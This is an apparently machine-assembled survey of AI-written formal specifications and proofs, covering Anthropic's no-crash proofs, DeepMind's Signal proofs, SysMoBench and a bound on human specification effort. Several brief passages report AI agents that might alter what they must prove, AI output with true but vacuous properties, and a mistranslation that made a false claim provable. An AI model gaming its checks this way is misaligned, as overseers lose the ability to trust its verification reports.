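Firms could fill some of these gaps with little extra work. When Amazon's specialists searched the company's code for TLA+ models in 2023, they could also have counted how many of those models had changed along with the code they describe. That count would have given the first public estimate of how many specifications engineers keep up to date.

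## What AI already does in specification work

Most of the industrial projects described so far began before AI could write long proofs. In the last months of 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each published millions of lines of machine-checked proof that AI agents had written about widely used software. Someone still had to decide what the proofs should establish. Anthropic relied largely on existing tests for this, while DeepMind's staff worked it out with the help of an AI agent.

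### Proofs from existing fuzz tests

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's language model, Claude, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal methods company. According to Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzz tests on open-source software. A fuzz test feeds automatically generated inputs to a program and watches for crashes. For `copy_name`, the C function whose size check forgot the final zero byte, a fuzz test could look like this:

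```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    char to[8];
    copy_name(to, 8, (const char *)data, size);
    return 0;
}
```

The fuzzer calls this function repeatedly with different data. If the data is exactly eight bytes long, `copy_name` writes past the end of `to`. Anthropic turned tests of this kind into theorems. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the theorems state that for any input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. Claude wrote the proofs for Rocq, a proof assistant, whose kernel checked them.

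People had therefore written much of the specification before the project began. When they wrote each fuzz test, they chose which functions to call and how to turn raw bytes into arguments, and the rule against crashing is the same for every library. The harnesses for AWS C Common called functions in the middle of the library, so they first needed definitions of a valid list or buffer. A fuzz test accepts any bytes and builds its data with the library's own code, so it doesn't need those definitions. The prover still needs facts about the library's lists and buffers, but Claude could propose them without anyone reviewing them, because a false one would have made the proof fail.

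The property is also weak, because the theorem would still hold if `copy_name` copied the characters in reverse order. The test uses only one destination size, so an application that calls the function with a different size gets no guarantee. The proofs apply to single-threaded programs on RISC-V processors, with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified description of Linux. Most phones and servers use other processors and run differently compiled code.

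Rocq's kernel can't check whether the descriptions of the processor and Linux are accurate. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) points out that a proof about compiled code no longer depends on the compiler, but that people have to trust these two descriptions instead. Anthropic has invited others to check its work. It is publishing the trusted parts that were not already public, the proofs for programs that needed no changes, and the specifications of programs that Claude could not prove correct. Claude patched some libraries before proving them correct, and some of the bugs it found had gone unnoticed for years.

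The project took a few weeks. Smith puts the proofs at 180 million lines and Keles at a billion, but nobody needs to read them if the kernel is sound. The post has fifteen authors, including Nickolai Zeldovich and Jason Gross, who had both worked on verified software for years. The project is therefore good evidence of what specialists can do with AI, but little evidence of whether the maintainers of an ordinary library could do the same.

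### The trusted part of the Signal proofs

Google DeepMind chose a target that is much harder to specify: the encrypted messaging service Signal, whose users care about security as well as crashes. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved several security properties of Signal's code. One is forward secrecy, which means someone who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages. Another is post-compromise security, which means a conversation becomes private again some time after such a theft.

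People guided one AI agent while it wrote the specification in Lean. Other agents then searched for proofs on their own. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification, so the prover agents could not make their task easier by changing what they had to prove.

The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, although DeepMind's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), mentions only "over three million". The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and a description of the processor's instructions. Only about one line needs human scrutiny for every 250 that don't, but 26,000 lines is still more than fifty times the length of ShardStore's reference models. Later projects could reuse the description of the processor, but each new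 protocol would need its own security properties.

EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that DeepMind verified only a small program that uses Signal's library for one-to-one conversations, not the whole library. Someone had to choose what this program would do, just as someone had to write each of Anthropic's fuzz tests.

### Tests of AI on models of real systems

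Proofs about compiled code don't require anyone to simplify the program. A TLA+ model does, because its author has to decide which details to leave out. Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SysMoBench*, tested whether AI could do this for eleven pieces of existing software, from a 213-line lock to the 5,360 lines that elect a leader in ZooKeeper. The AI received the source code and had to write a TLA+ model of it. The researchers scored each model in four stages:

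1. Does the model follow the rules of TLA+ syntax?
2. How many of its steps can TLC run without an error?
3. How many of the steps recorded from the real program does the model allow?
4. How many of the system's known invariants and liveness properties does it satisfy?

Models with syntax errors were not tested further, and neither were most of those that failed to run properly. Each AI had five attempts and could correct errors up to three times in each, but only its best attempt counted.

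On the simplest system, a lock that a thread keeps trying to take until it succeeds, all four language models wrote TLA+ that parsed and ran. Claude Sonnet 4 got full marks at every stage. The results for etcd, a data store that uses the Raft protocol, were far worse. The versions in the table date from May to August 2025, and "translation" means that a separate program guided the AI through the code statement by statement:

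| Language model and method | Syntax | Runs | Matches the code | Satisfies the properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, direct | 100% | 25% | 8% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, translation | 100% | 67% | 15% | 92% |
| GPT-5, direct | 48% | – | – | – |
| GPT-5, translation | 100% | 20% | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, direct | 50% | – | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, translation | 44% | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek R1, direct | 50% | – | – | – |
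| DeepSeek R1, translation | 100% | 0% | – | – |

In the second row, Claude's model satisfied 92% of the properties but matched only 15% of the recorded steps, apparently two out of thirteen. Both scores are possible because a model can describe a correct protocol that isn't the one in the code. In a May 2026 article for SIGOPS, a society for operating-systems research, the same researchers wrote that Claude had once given them a polished specification of etcd that closely resembled the one in the original Raft paper. An engineer who ran only TLC would not have noticed the problem.

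By then, according to a daily.dev summary of the article, recent language models from the Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek families scored nearly 100% on syntax but averaged about 46% on matching the code and 41% on the properties. Some of their specifications reached states that the real system never enters, and others missed states that it always enters.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from ZooKeeper. ZooKeeper's code stores one vote per server, so a new vote replaces the old one. The AI's specification kept every vote in a set, including the old ones. Suppose server 1 votes for server 2 and then changes its vote to server 3. ZooKeeper now has one vote from server 1, but the specification has two, and could count server 1 towards a majority for either candidate. The mistake takes up very little of the specification, and a reviewer would need to know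 the Java code to notice it.

Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can run tools and revise their work, did significantly better than language models alone. The researchers also developed their own agent, Specula, which won first prize in the TLA+ Foundation's *GenAI-accelerated TLA+ challenge* in 2025. The foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia had invited submissions that combined TLA+ with AI. The entries were separate projects without common tasks, so the prize doesn't measure how accurate Specula's models are. Specula checks its drafts against recordings of the real program, the stage where the language models in the table did worst. A later version found the 15 unconfirmed bugs in MongoDB.

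SysMoBench leaves several jobs to people. For each system, the researchers listed the steps the model had to include and the details it should omit. They also wrote the properties, and an AI only adapted them to the names in each model. Adding etcd took one researcher four days, and most of the effort in adding a system goes into making the program record its steps. CCF's engineers at Microsoft had to do all of this too.

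Demirbas reviewed the benchmark in a blog post also called *SysMoBench* (2026). He objects that five of its seven distributed systems are variations on reaching agreement or electing a leader. Published TLA+ models are easiest to find for these protocols, so the benchmark may be a poor guide to how AI would handle a system a firm had invented itself. He also doubts that engineers will do the work of adding their own systems to the benchmark if AI is going to fail at modelling them.

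Researchers have also tested AI on a different task, writing specifications from English descriptions with no code to follow. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) found that the TLA+ parser rejected even the best-performing AI's output in most runs. *TLA-Prover*, a language model trained specifically for TLA+, solved 9 of 30 test problems. These results look much worse than SysMoBench's, probably in part because SysMoBench let the AI see error messages and try again.

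### Copying a program into a formal language

AI can avoid choosing a level of detail by copying everything. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite functions from CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, line by line in Lean. Before trying to prove anything, the agents compared each copy with the real function on tens of thousands of inputs. An agent that had not written the copy then reviewed the work. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed, about 16% of CPython.

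Amazon's IAM specialists worked in the same order, and their comparison on random inputs still missed some errors in the specification. Some of the copies of CPython's functions probably contain similar errors.

The work also produced 418 bug reports. Most concern small faults, but about 55 describe ways for ordinary Python code to crash the interpreter or corrupt memory. Crashes are clearly wrong, but other odd behaviour is harder to judge, because Python has no precise written definition and a faithful copy reproduces whatever the original does. Unlike ShardStore's reference models, the Lean code can't serve as a short statement of the correct behaviour, because it is 613,318 lines long.

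Other researchers have had AI suggest what the correct behaviour should be. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues describe an agent they built to infer general properties that a Python package should have and test them on many inputs. It found bugs in NumPy, SciPy and Pandas, which are all widely used for data analysis. The researchers checked the results extensively by hand before reporting anything, because a failed test can also mean that the AI guessed the wrong property.

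### AI-drafted models inside firms

The engineers at DynamoDB, Azure Storage and MongoDB who used AI to draft TLA+ all either worked with people who knew the language or worked on a system they knew well. The P team's tool for drafting models from design documents is so far known only from a product description, and no one has published an account of how good the drafts are.

Tolmach and Klaus discuss a case at Anthropic in which a person did much less of the work. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, gave Claude Opus 5.5 a couple of short prompts asking it to formalise the company's toolkit for building agents in Lean and sometimes in TLA+. This led to 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs and race conditions. Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which sells verification services and so benefits if experts are still needed, but they accept that the bugs were real.

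They object that Claude's model of the toolkit was only Claude's interpretation of the code. It might leave out what happens after an error, for example, and no proof would reveal the omission. This matters little when the model leads to a bug, because an engineer can reproduce the bug in the real program. But if a run like this finds nothing, the engineer can't tell whether the code is sound or the model is missing the faulty part. Keles similarly says that people can check a bug report themselves, but few can judge the definitions that a claim of verification depends on.

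### Kiro, Bedrock and PDD Kit

Some products let people approve a specification without reading any formal notation. In Kiro, Amazon's AI tool for developing software, a developer describes a feature and the AI drafts requirements. The developer corrects and approves them, and Kiro turns them into tests. A requirement for an online shop might read: "When a customer returns an unopened item within 30 days, the system shall refund the price." A tool can test this on thousands of invented purchases, much as ShardStore's tests try random operations. The developer still has to notice that the 30 days could start with either the order or the delivery.

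Amazon's Bedrock, a service for building applications on language models, offers automated reasoning checks for a different purpose. They check whether a chatbot's answers agree with a company's policy. An AI translates the policy document into logical rules, and someone who knows the policy reviews them. Suppose the document says that customers may return unopened items within 30 days and that sale items are not refundable. A direct translation would be:

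```
unopened and days <= 30   =>  refundable
on_sale                   =>  not refundable
```

The two rules contradict each other if a customer returns an unopened sale item after ten days. A solver can find the conflict, but a person has to decide which rule takes priority. If the reviewer adds `and not on_sale` to the first condition, the rules become consistent but are still incomplete. They list conditions for a refund but don't rule out refunds in other cases, so the chatbot can tell a customer that an opened item is refundable without breaking either rule. A shop manager would know at once that this answer was wrong, but might well not notice the missing rule when reading the list.

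With both products, developers and policy experts write specifications instead of formal methods specialists. How well this works depends on how often they catch wrong requirements during review, which descriptions of the products' features can't show. Participants in Siu and colleagues' experiment often approved invalid constraints, but they were reading formal notation. People might do better with English sentences, examples and contradictions found by a solver.

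GitHub and Microsoft Research are trying this on ordinary code. *PDD Kit* (Lavaee, Philipose and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype in which an AI reads an existing program and asks the developers about cases they may have overlooked. It records their answers in plain language, for example that only administrators' accounts may receive administrator tokens. After two reviewers approve the record, the AI translates what it can into contracts for Verus, a verifier for Rust, and covers the rest with tests. If the contracts contradict each other, the prototype asks the developers to resolve the conflict. The prototype appeared in November 2026, and the paper's diagram of how much reviewing time it saves is not based on measurements.

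### Whether the formal statement means what people intended

Lavaee and colleagues designed the approval step to guard against what they call "vibe verification", the true but useless properties that Wayne also found in AI-written specifications. Tolmach and Klaus give a mathematical example from a 2026 paper by Cornish and colleagues, who gave an AI the deliberately false claim that if 3<sup>x</sup> = 5, then 3<sup>x+2</sup> = 51. The right answer is 45, because 3<sup>x+2</sup> is nine times 3<sup>x</sup>. The AI translated the claim into Lean but made `x` a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3<sup>x</sup> = 5, and Lean accepts any conclusion from an impossible assumption, including 51. The impossible condition in one of the AWS C Common harnesses had the same effect.

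A second AI can catch some of these errors. Tolmach and Klaus cite research on AI-written contracts for Verus, some of which accepted wrong outputs or rejected correct ones. AI reviewers missed a quarter of these failures. Running the specification on examples would expose many of them, as long as someone knows the correct outputs.

*An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how the cryptography company Succinct used Claude to verify the mathematics in one of its own papers, with people reviewing the definitions. The work took one to two times as long as writing the paper and revealed a real bug. As far as the team could tell, Claude never tried to cheat. When a mistake in the definitions made one theorem weaker than the paper's claim, Claude proved the stronger version anyway. The team struggled to read the definitions closely enough. They found most of the mistakes only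 after building a tool to make the definitions easier to review, and they advise others to build one at the start.

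## How far human specification work can keep up with AI-written code

When AI writes the code and the proofs, the work that people still do limits how many projects they can finish. If a project takes 100 working days and people spend 10 of them on the specification, the project will still take 10 days even if AI removes all the other work. The same people can therefore finish at most ten times as many projects. More generally, if the specification takes a fraction *s* of the working days, the limit is 1/*s* times as many. The same arithmetic, called Amdahl's law, gives the limit on how much a faster component can speed up a whole computer program.

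*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) derives a similar limit for any work that people share with AI. In its hardest case, human effort is proportional to (ν + c)E, where E is the size of the task, ν measures how much of it is new, and c measures the effort of checking the result. Automatic checking can reduce c but not ν, because someone still has to define a correct answer before a tool can recognise it.

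### The bound for seL4 and for an online shop

The best published breakdown of effort comes from seL4, the operating system kernel whose developers reported in 2009 that they had proved 8,700 lines of C correct. The table leaves out nine person-years that they spent on general proof tools:

| Work on seL4 | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 0.3 |
| Prototype in the language Haskell, including design and testing | 2.0 |
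| C code | 0.2 |
| Proof | 11.0 |
| Total | 13.5 |

If people had to write only the abstract specification, *s* would be 2.5% and output could rise at most about 40-fold. But the designers recorded most of their decisions in the Haskell prototype, which a program then translated into a second, more detailed specification. If people also had to write the prototype, *s* would be 17% and the limit would fall to just under 6-fold.

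In an invented example, a team builds the refund system for an online shop in 100 working days. It spends 25 days agreeing on the rules and writing them down, 40 on code, 25 on testing and 10 on the release. An ordinary product like this has no proof to write, so AI has less work to remove. Here *s* is 25%, so output can rise at most fourfold.

### Why the bound can mislead

The calculation treats specification and proof as separate jobs, but people change the specification as they attempt the proof. The first stage of the seL4 proof, which connected the two specifications, took eight person-years and led to about 300 changes in the abstract one. About half of the changes at this stage fixed faults in the algorithms or design, and the rest made the proof easier. The published figures don't show how long people spent deciding what to change. If that took a tenth of the eight person-years,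 *s* rises from 2.5% to 8%, and the limit falls from 40 to 12.

AI-written proofs can still require human decisions. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) describes agents that write and repair proofs for a widely used compression library. The agents may also propose changes to a function's contract, but a person must approve each change before the agents use it in other proofs. The work exposed code that adds zero to a null pointer, which the C standard doesn't define. Someone has to decide whether to rewrite such code or accept it.

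Programmers also make many small decisions while they write code. A programmer working on refunds might realise that a customer can return one item from a discounted pair, and ask the shop how much to refund. If AI writes the code, it must ask the same question or choose an answer itself. So some of the 40 days of coding were specification work, and the true *s* was higher than 25%.

Suppose the shop's team also has to spend 10 days reviewing formal specifications and 5 days updating them. The team then needs 40 days instead of 25, and the limit falls from 4 to 2.5. On seL4, one change to how programs answer each other's messages affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to verify again. AI could now do much of that work, so people would mainly have to review what the change meant for the specification.

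AI can also shorten the specification work itself, which raises the limit. The 1/*s* bound applies only while AI doesn't help with the specification. If AI halves the shop's original 25 days of specification work, people need 27.5 days, including review and updates, and output can rise 3.6 times.

The industrial cases are a poor guide to *s* elsewhere, because most cover small, critical components with stable requirements.

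The share of software with a specification can fall even if each person produces more specifications. Keles suggests that AI might increase the amount of software tenfold. If it does, and people produce four times as many specifications, the share will fall to 40% of its former level. *Intent Formalization* (2026) warns that developers increasingly accept AI-written code with little or no review.

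### What people did when AI wrote the proofs

Recent projects give a rough idea of how much human work remains. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how two researchers used Claude to verify xv6, a small operating system for teaching. The work took 102 days and at least 6,058 human prompts, or about 30 per researcher per day. Most prompts were short instructions, such as to finish a particular proof. In the longer ones, the researchers chose an abstraction for Claude to use or rejected one it had proposed.

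Agents needed 29 days to verify SafeJIT, a program that translates other programs into machine code as they run. According to *SafeJIT* (2026), the proof is about 75 times as long as the code. Once the specifications were ready and several agents could work at once, the remaining functions took three days. Agents had already proved some functions before then, so the other 26 days weren't all spent on specifications. *SafeJIT* also warns that whoever writes the proof shouldn't be the only one to check the proof's description of the machine.

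*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) reports that Microsoft's cryptographers took about six months to verify one layer of the ML-KEM encryption standard before AI agents improved. An agent now needs about a week to formalise, implement and verify a whole additional algorithm, and people need a few days to review the result. The cryptographers decline to calculate a productivity gain because their tools changed so much in the meantime. They also started from detailed public standards, so other people had already made most of the decisions.

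AI seems to have sped up specification too. The seL4 team wrote its 4,900-line abstract specification at about 60 lines per working day. At that pace, one person would need almost two years to write the 26,000 trusted lines behind Google DeepMind's Signal proofs. EconoTimes reports that DeepMind's whole project took four weeks. The comparison is rough, because several people worked on Signal and many of the trusted lines describe a processor's instructions, which are more repetitive than a kernel's behaviour. Nobody can calculate *s* from any of these projects' figures, because calendar days and prompts don't measure hours of human work.

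### The case that specification will keep up

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expects AI to bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. He argues that for most systems, bugs cost less than the proofs that would prevent them. The seL4 proof, for example, needed 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for every line of C. If AI writes the proofs, that cost falls sharply. AI's tendency to invent things does little harm here, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the AI has to try again.

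He also thinks AI makes verification more necessary, because people would rather have a proof than review large amounts of AI-written code. He accepts that the hard part will become writing the specification, which still takes expertise. But writing a specification is much quicker than writing a proof by hand, and AI can help translate between formal and ordinary language. Some meaning may be lost in translation, but he considers that risk manageable. He expects culture, not technology, to become the limiting factor.

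De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, predicts that specification will become the core of engineering. He thinks good engineers already know what they want to build but lack the resources to prove that they have built it. He also proposes a shortcut in which a person and an AI write a simple, slow program that is obviously correct, and the AI then writes a fast version and proves that it gives the same results.

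Amazon's experience supports this shortcut more strongly than it supports any other part of the optimistic case. ShardStore's reference models are simple programs of this kind, and product engineers keep them up to date. The shortcut works less well when even the simple version is hard to get right, as it was for Amazon's authorization engine.

De Moura's main example is zlib, a compression library used in countless programs. An AI with little human guidance rewrote it in Lean and proved that for any data under one gigabyte:

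```
decompress(compress(data, level)) = data
```

This line takes seconds to write and captures an important property of the program. It is only a partial specification, since two functions that copied their input unchanged would also satisfy it. The new version also passed zlib's existing tests, which is some evidence that it uses the right file format.

Some properties need even less new text. EconoTimes reports that the no-crash proofs for 123 libraries were based on 239 existing fuzz tests, about two per library. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that these tests were converted into specifications automatically. For this property, *s* is close to zero, so the bound sets no useful limit.

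Checking only for crashes won't reveal that a program pays the same refund twice. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes such faults as violations of a program's implicit rules, which automated tools rarely detect. Anthropic's researchers tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best. AI may therefore catch some violations of unwritten rules. But proving that a program never violates a rule is much harder than finding a few violations, and it requires the rule to be written down.

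### Who decides what the software should do

Sceptics reply that people often don't know exactly what they want. Meyer (2025) points out in *AI for software engineering* that telling an AI what to build is a form of requirements engineering, one of the hardest parts of the field. Wayne (2026), a long-time teacher of TLA+, notes in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that nobody can verify a property without first having one. TLA+ also can't express some requirements. A TLA+ property is true or false of a single behaviour, so it can't require that at most 0.1% of runs time out.

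Experiments support the view that the specification matters more than the proof. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), AI agents tried to fix real problems reported in software projects. Giving them a correct specification raised their success rate from 85% to 94–96%, depending on the verification tool, but asking them to write their own specification first didn't help. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) argues that as agents get better at code and proofs, the bottleneck becomes turning informal intentions into the right formal statement. However, the 85% success rate without a supplied specification shows that agents can often work out what people want from an ordinary description.

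AI reviewers do worse on rules that only specialists know. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small experiments in which AI models from four families reviewed code with planted bugs. The models reliably caught common errors at the edges of a range, but all of them missed a violation of an American medical-coding rule. An executable specification caught the violation. Some models confidently defended the wrong version of a rule about aircraft fuel reserves.

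An optimist can answer that hospitals and airlines already employ people who know these rules and could give examples in plain language for AI to formalise. De Moura adds that a public specification at least shows what someone decided, whereas the same decision in code is easy to overlook. These replies are convincing where an expert already knows the answer, but they help less with the shop's half-returned pair, because nobody there has made a decision yet.

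### Training and understanding

Kleppmann guesses that only a few hundred people can write proofs like seL4's. Far more can learn to write a model, as Amazon's early TLA+ users did, and AI now handles much of the notation. But people who can read a formula may still approve a wrong one, and they will have many more to review. Keles suggests that AI may have multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by a thousand. The small community that used to examine each new proof can't keep up, so automatic checks of specifications matter more than training alone.

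DeepMind's researchers ran such a check by putting two old bugs back into Signal's code, and the agents proved that each one violated the specification. *Verus-SpecGym* runs AI-written specifications on difficult cases that people devised to break real programs. Both methods catch some bad specifications without a reviewer reading every line, but only if someone has already found the bug or the difficult case.

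The doubt about engineers' understanding is harder to answer. Desai and Hochstein both report that people notice problems in a design while modelling it. If AI writes the model, engineers may lose this benefit even when the model is perfect.

Tolmach and Klaus reply that formalising a design makes both the person and the AI reason explicitly about its assumptions. De Moura similarly expects failed proofs to reveal wrong assumptions and improve specifications. Both claims are plausible if the engineer takes part, but agents can also repair a specification without the engineer learning why it was wrong. Researchers could test whether taking part matters by having one group of engineers build a model with AI help and another review a finished AI draft, then asking both to predict how the design behaves in unusual failures. If the reviewers predicted as well as the builders, this objection would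 be much weaker.

### Predictions by type of software

The answer probably varies with how much of the specification already exists. Keles compares software to a car. A database is like the engine, which has a clear job, while a user interface is like the seat, whose quality depends on taste and has no formula. The predictions below follow the same direction, from software with ready-made rules to software whose owners have to invent them. All are for the end of 2028:

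| Software | Prediction | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| C libraries that read untrusted data | At least half of those in OSS-Fuzz have a current no-crash proof, and maintainers spend less than a day a year on its specification | Check the proofs against each library's latest release, for a common processor, and record maintainers' hours |
| Cryptography and message formats with a public standard | Experts need less than two weeks to specify and review a typical new algorithm | Record expert hours, and count specification errors found after release |
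| Storage engines and similar components | Product engineers write most new specifications, and each engineer produces three to ten times as much as before AI | Count who changes the specifications, and compare output at the same rate of serious faults |
| Distributed protocols | AI-written properties miss at least a fifth of known design bugs unless someone who knows the system corrects them | Put old bugs back into designs and count how many violate the properties |
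| Business applications | Most serious faults in AI-written code come from missing or wrong requirements | Have reviewers trace a random sample of faults to their causes |

The prediction for cryptography is the safest, because Microsoft's team already reports that review takes a few days per algorithm. The prediction for C libraries depends on whether maintainers want the proofs and whether someone pays to keep them current, both of which are more in doubt than AI's ability to write them.

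For storage engines, a gain of three to ten times leaves people with between a tenth and a third of the original work. ShardStore's engineers took over such work only after specialists had set it up. If AI can't do that setup, specialists will still write most new specifications and the prediction will be wrong.

The test for distributed protocols should use unpublished bugs, because an AI's training data may include the famous ones. It should also use protocols that a firm invented itself. If AI working alone caught more than four-fifths of the bugs, the prediction would be wrong, and the case for keeping product experts involved would be much weaker.

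Business applications are the hardest to predict because the industrial record of formal specification includes almost none. If most of their serious faults turn out to be ordinary coding errors, better testing or proof would help more than better requirements. Few of these applications are likely to get a complete formal specification by 2028. *Intent Formalization* counts ordinary tests as partial specifications, and many teams will probably write no others.

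Researchers need a better measure of human effort than lines of text. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) estimates that its method could cut the attention people spend on review by more than 90%. The planned test uses a "review-surface ratio", which compares the lines of specification with the lines of code and proof. The ratio is easy to calculate, but a long list of processor instructions may need less thought than one line about who gets a refund. The ratio also improves if an AI writes a longer proof, even when the specification stays the same.

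Hours of human work would be a better measure, divided between deciding, writing, reviewing and updating. Firms that use coding agents already have part of this data in the agents' transcripts, which show when people gave instructions and what they asked for. The xv6 researchers counted prompts in theirs but had lost some of the data because Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default. A firm that wants to know its own *s* has to start saving transcripts before the project begins.
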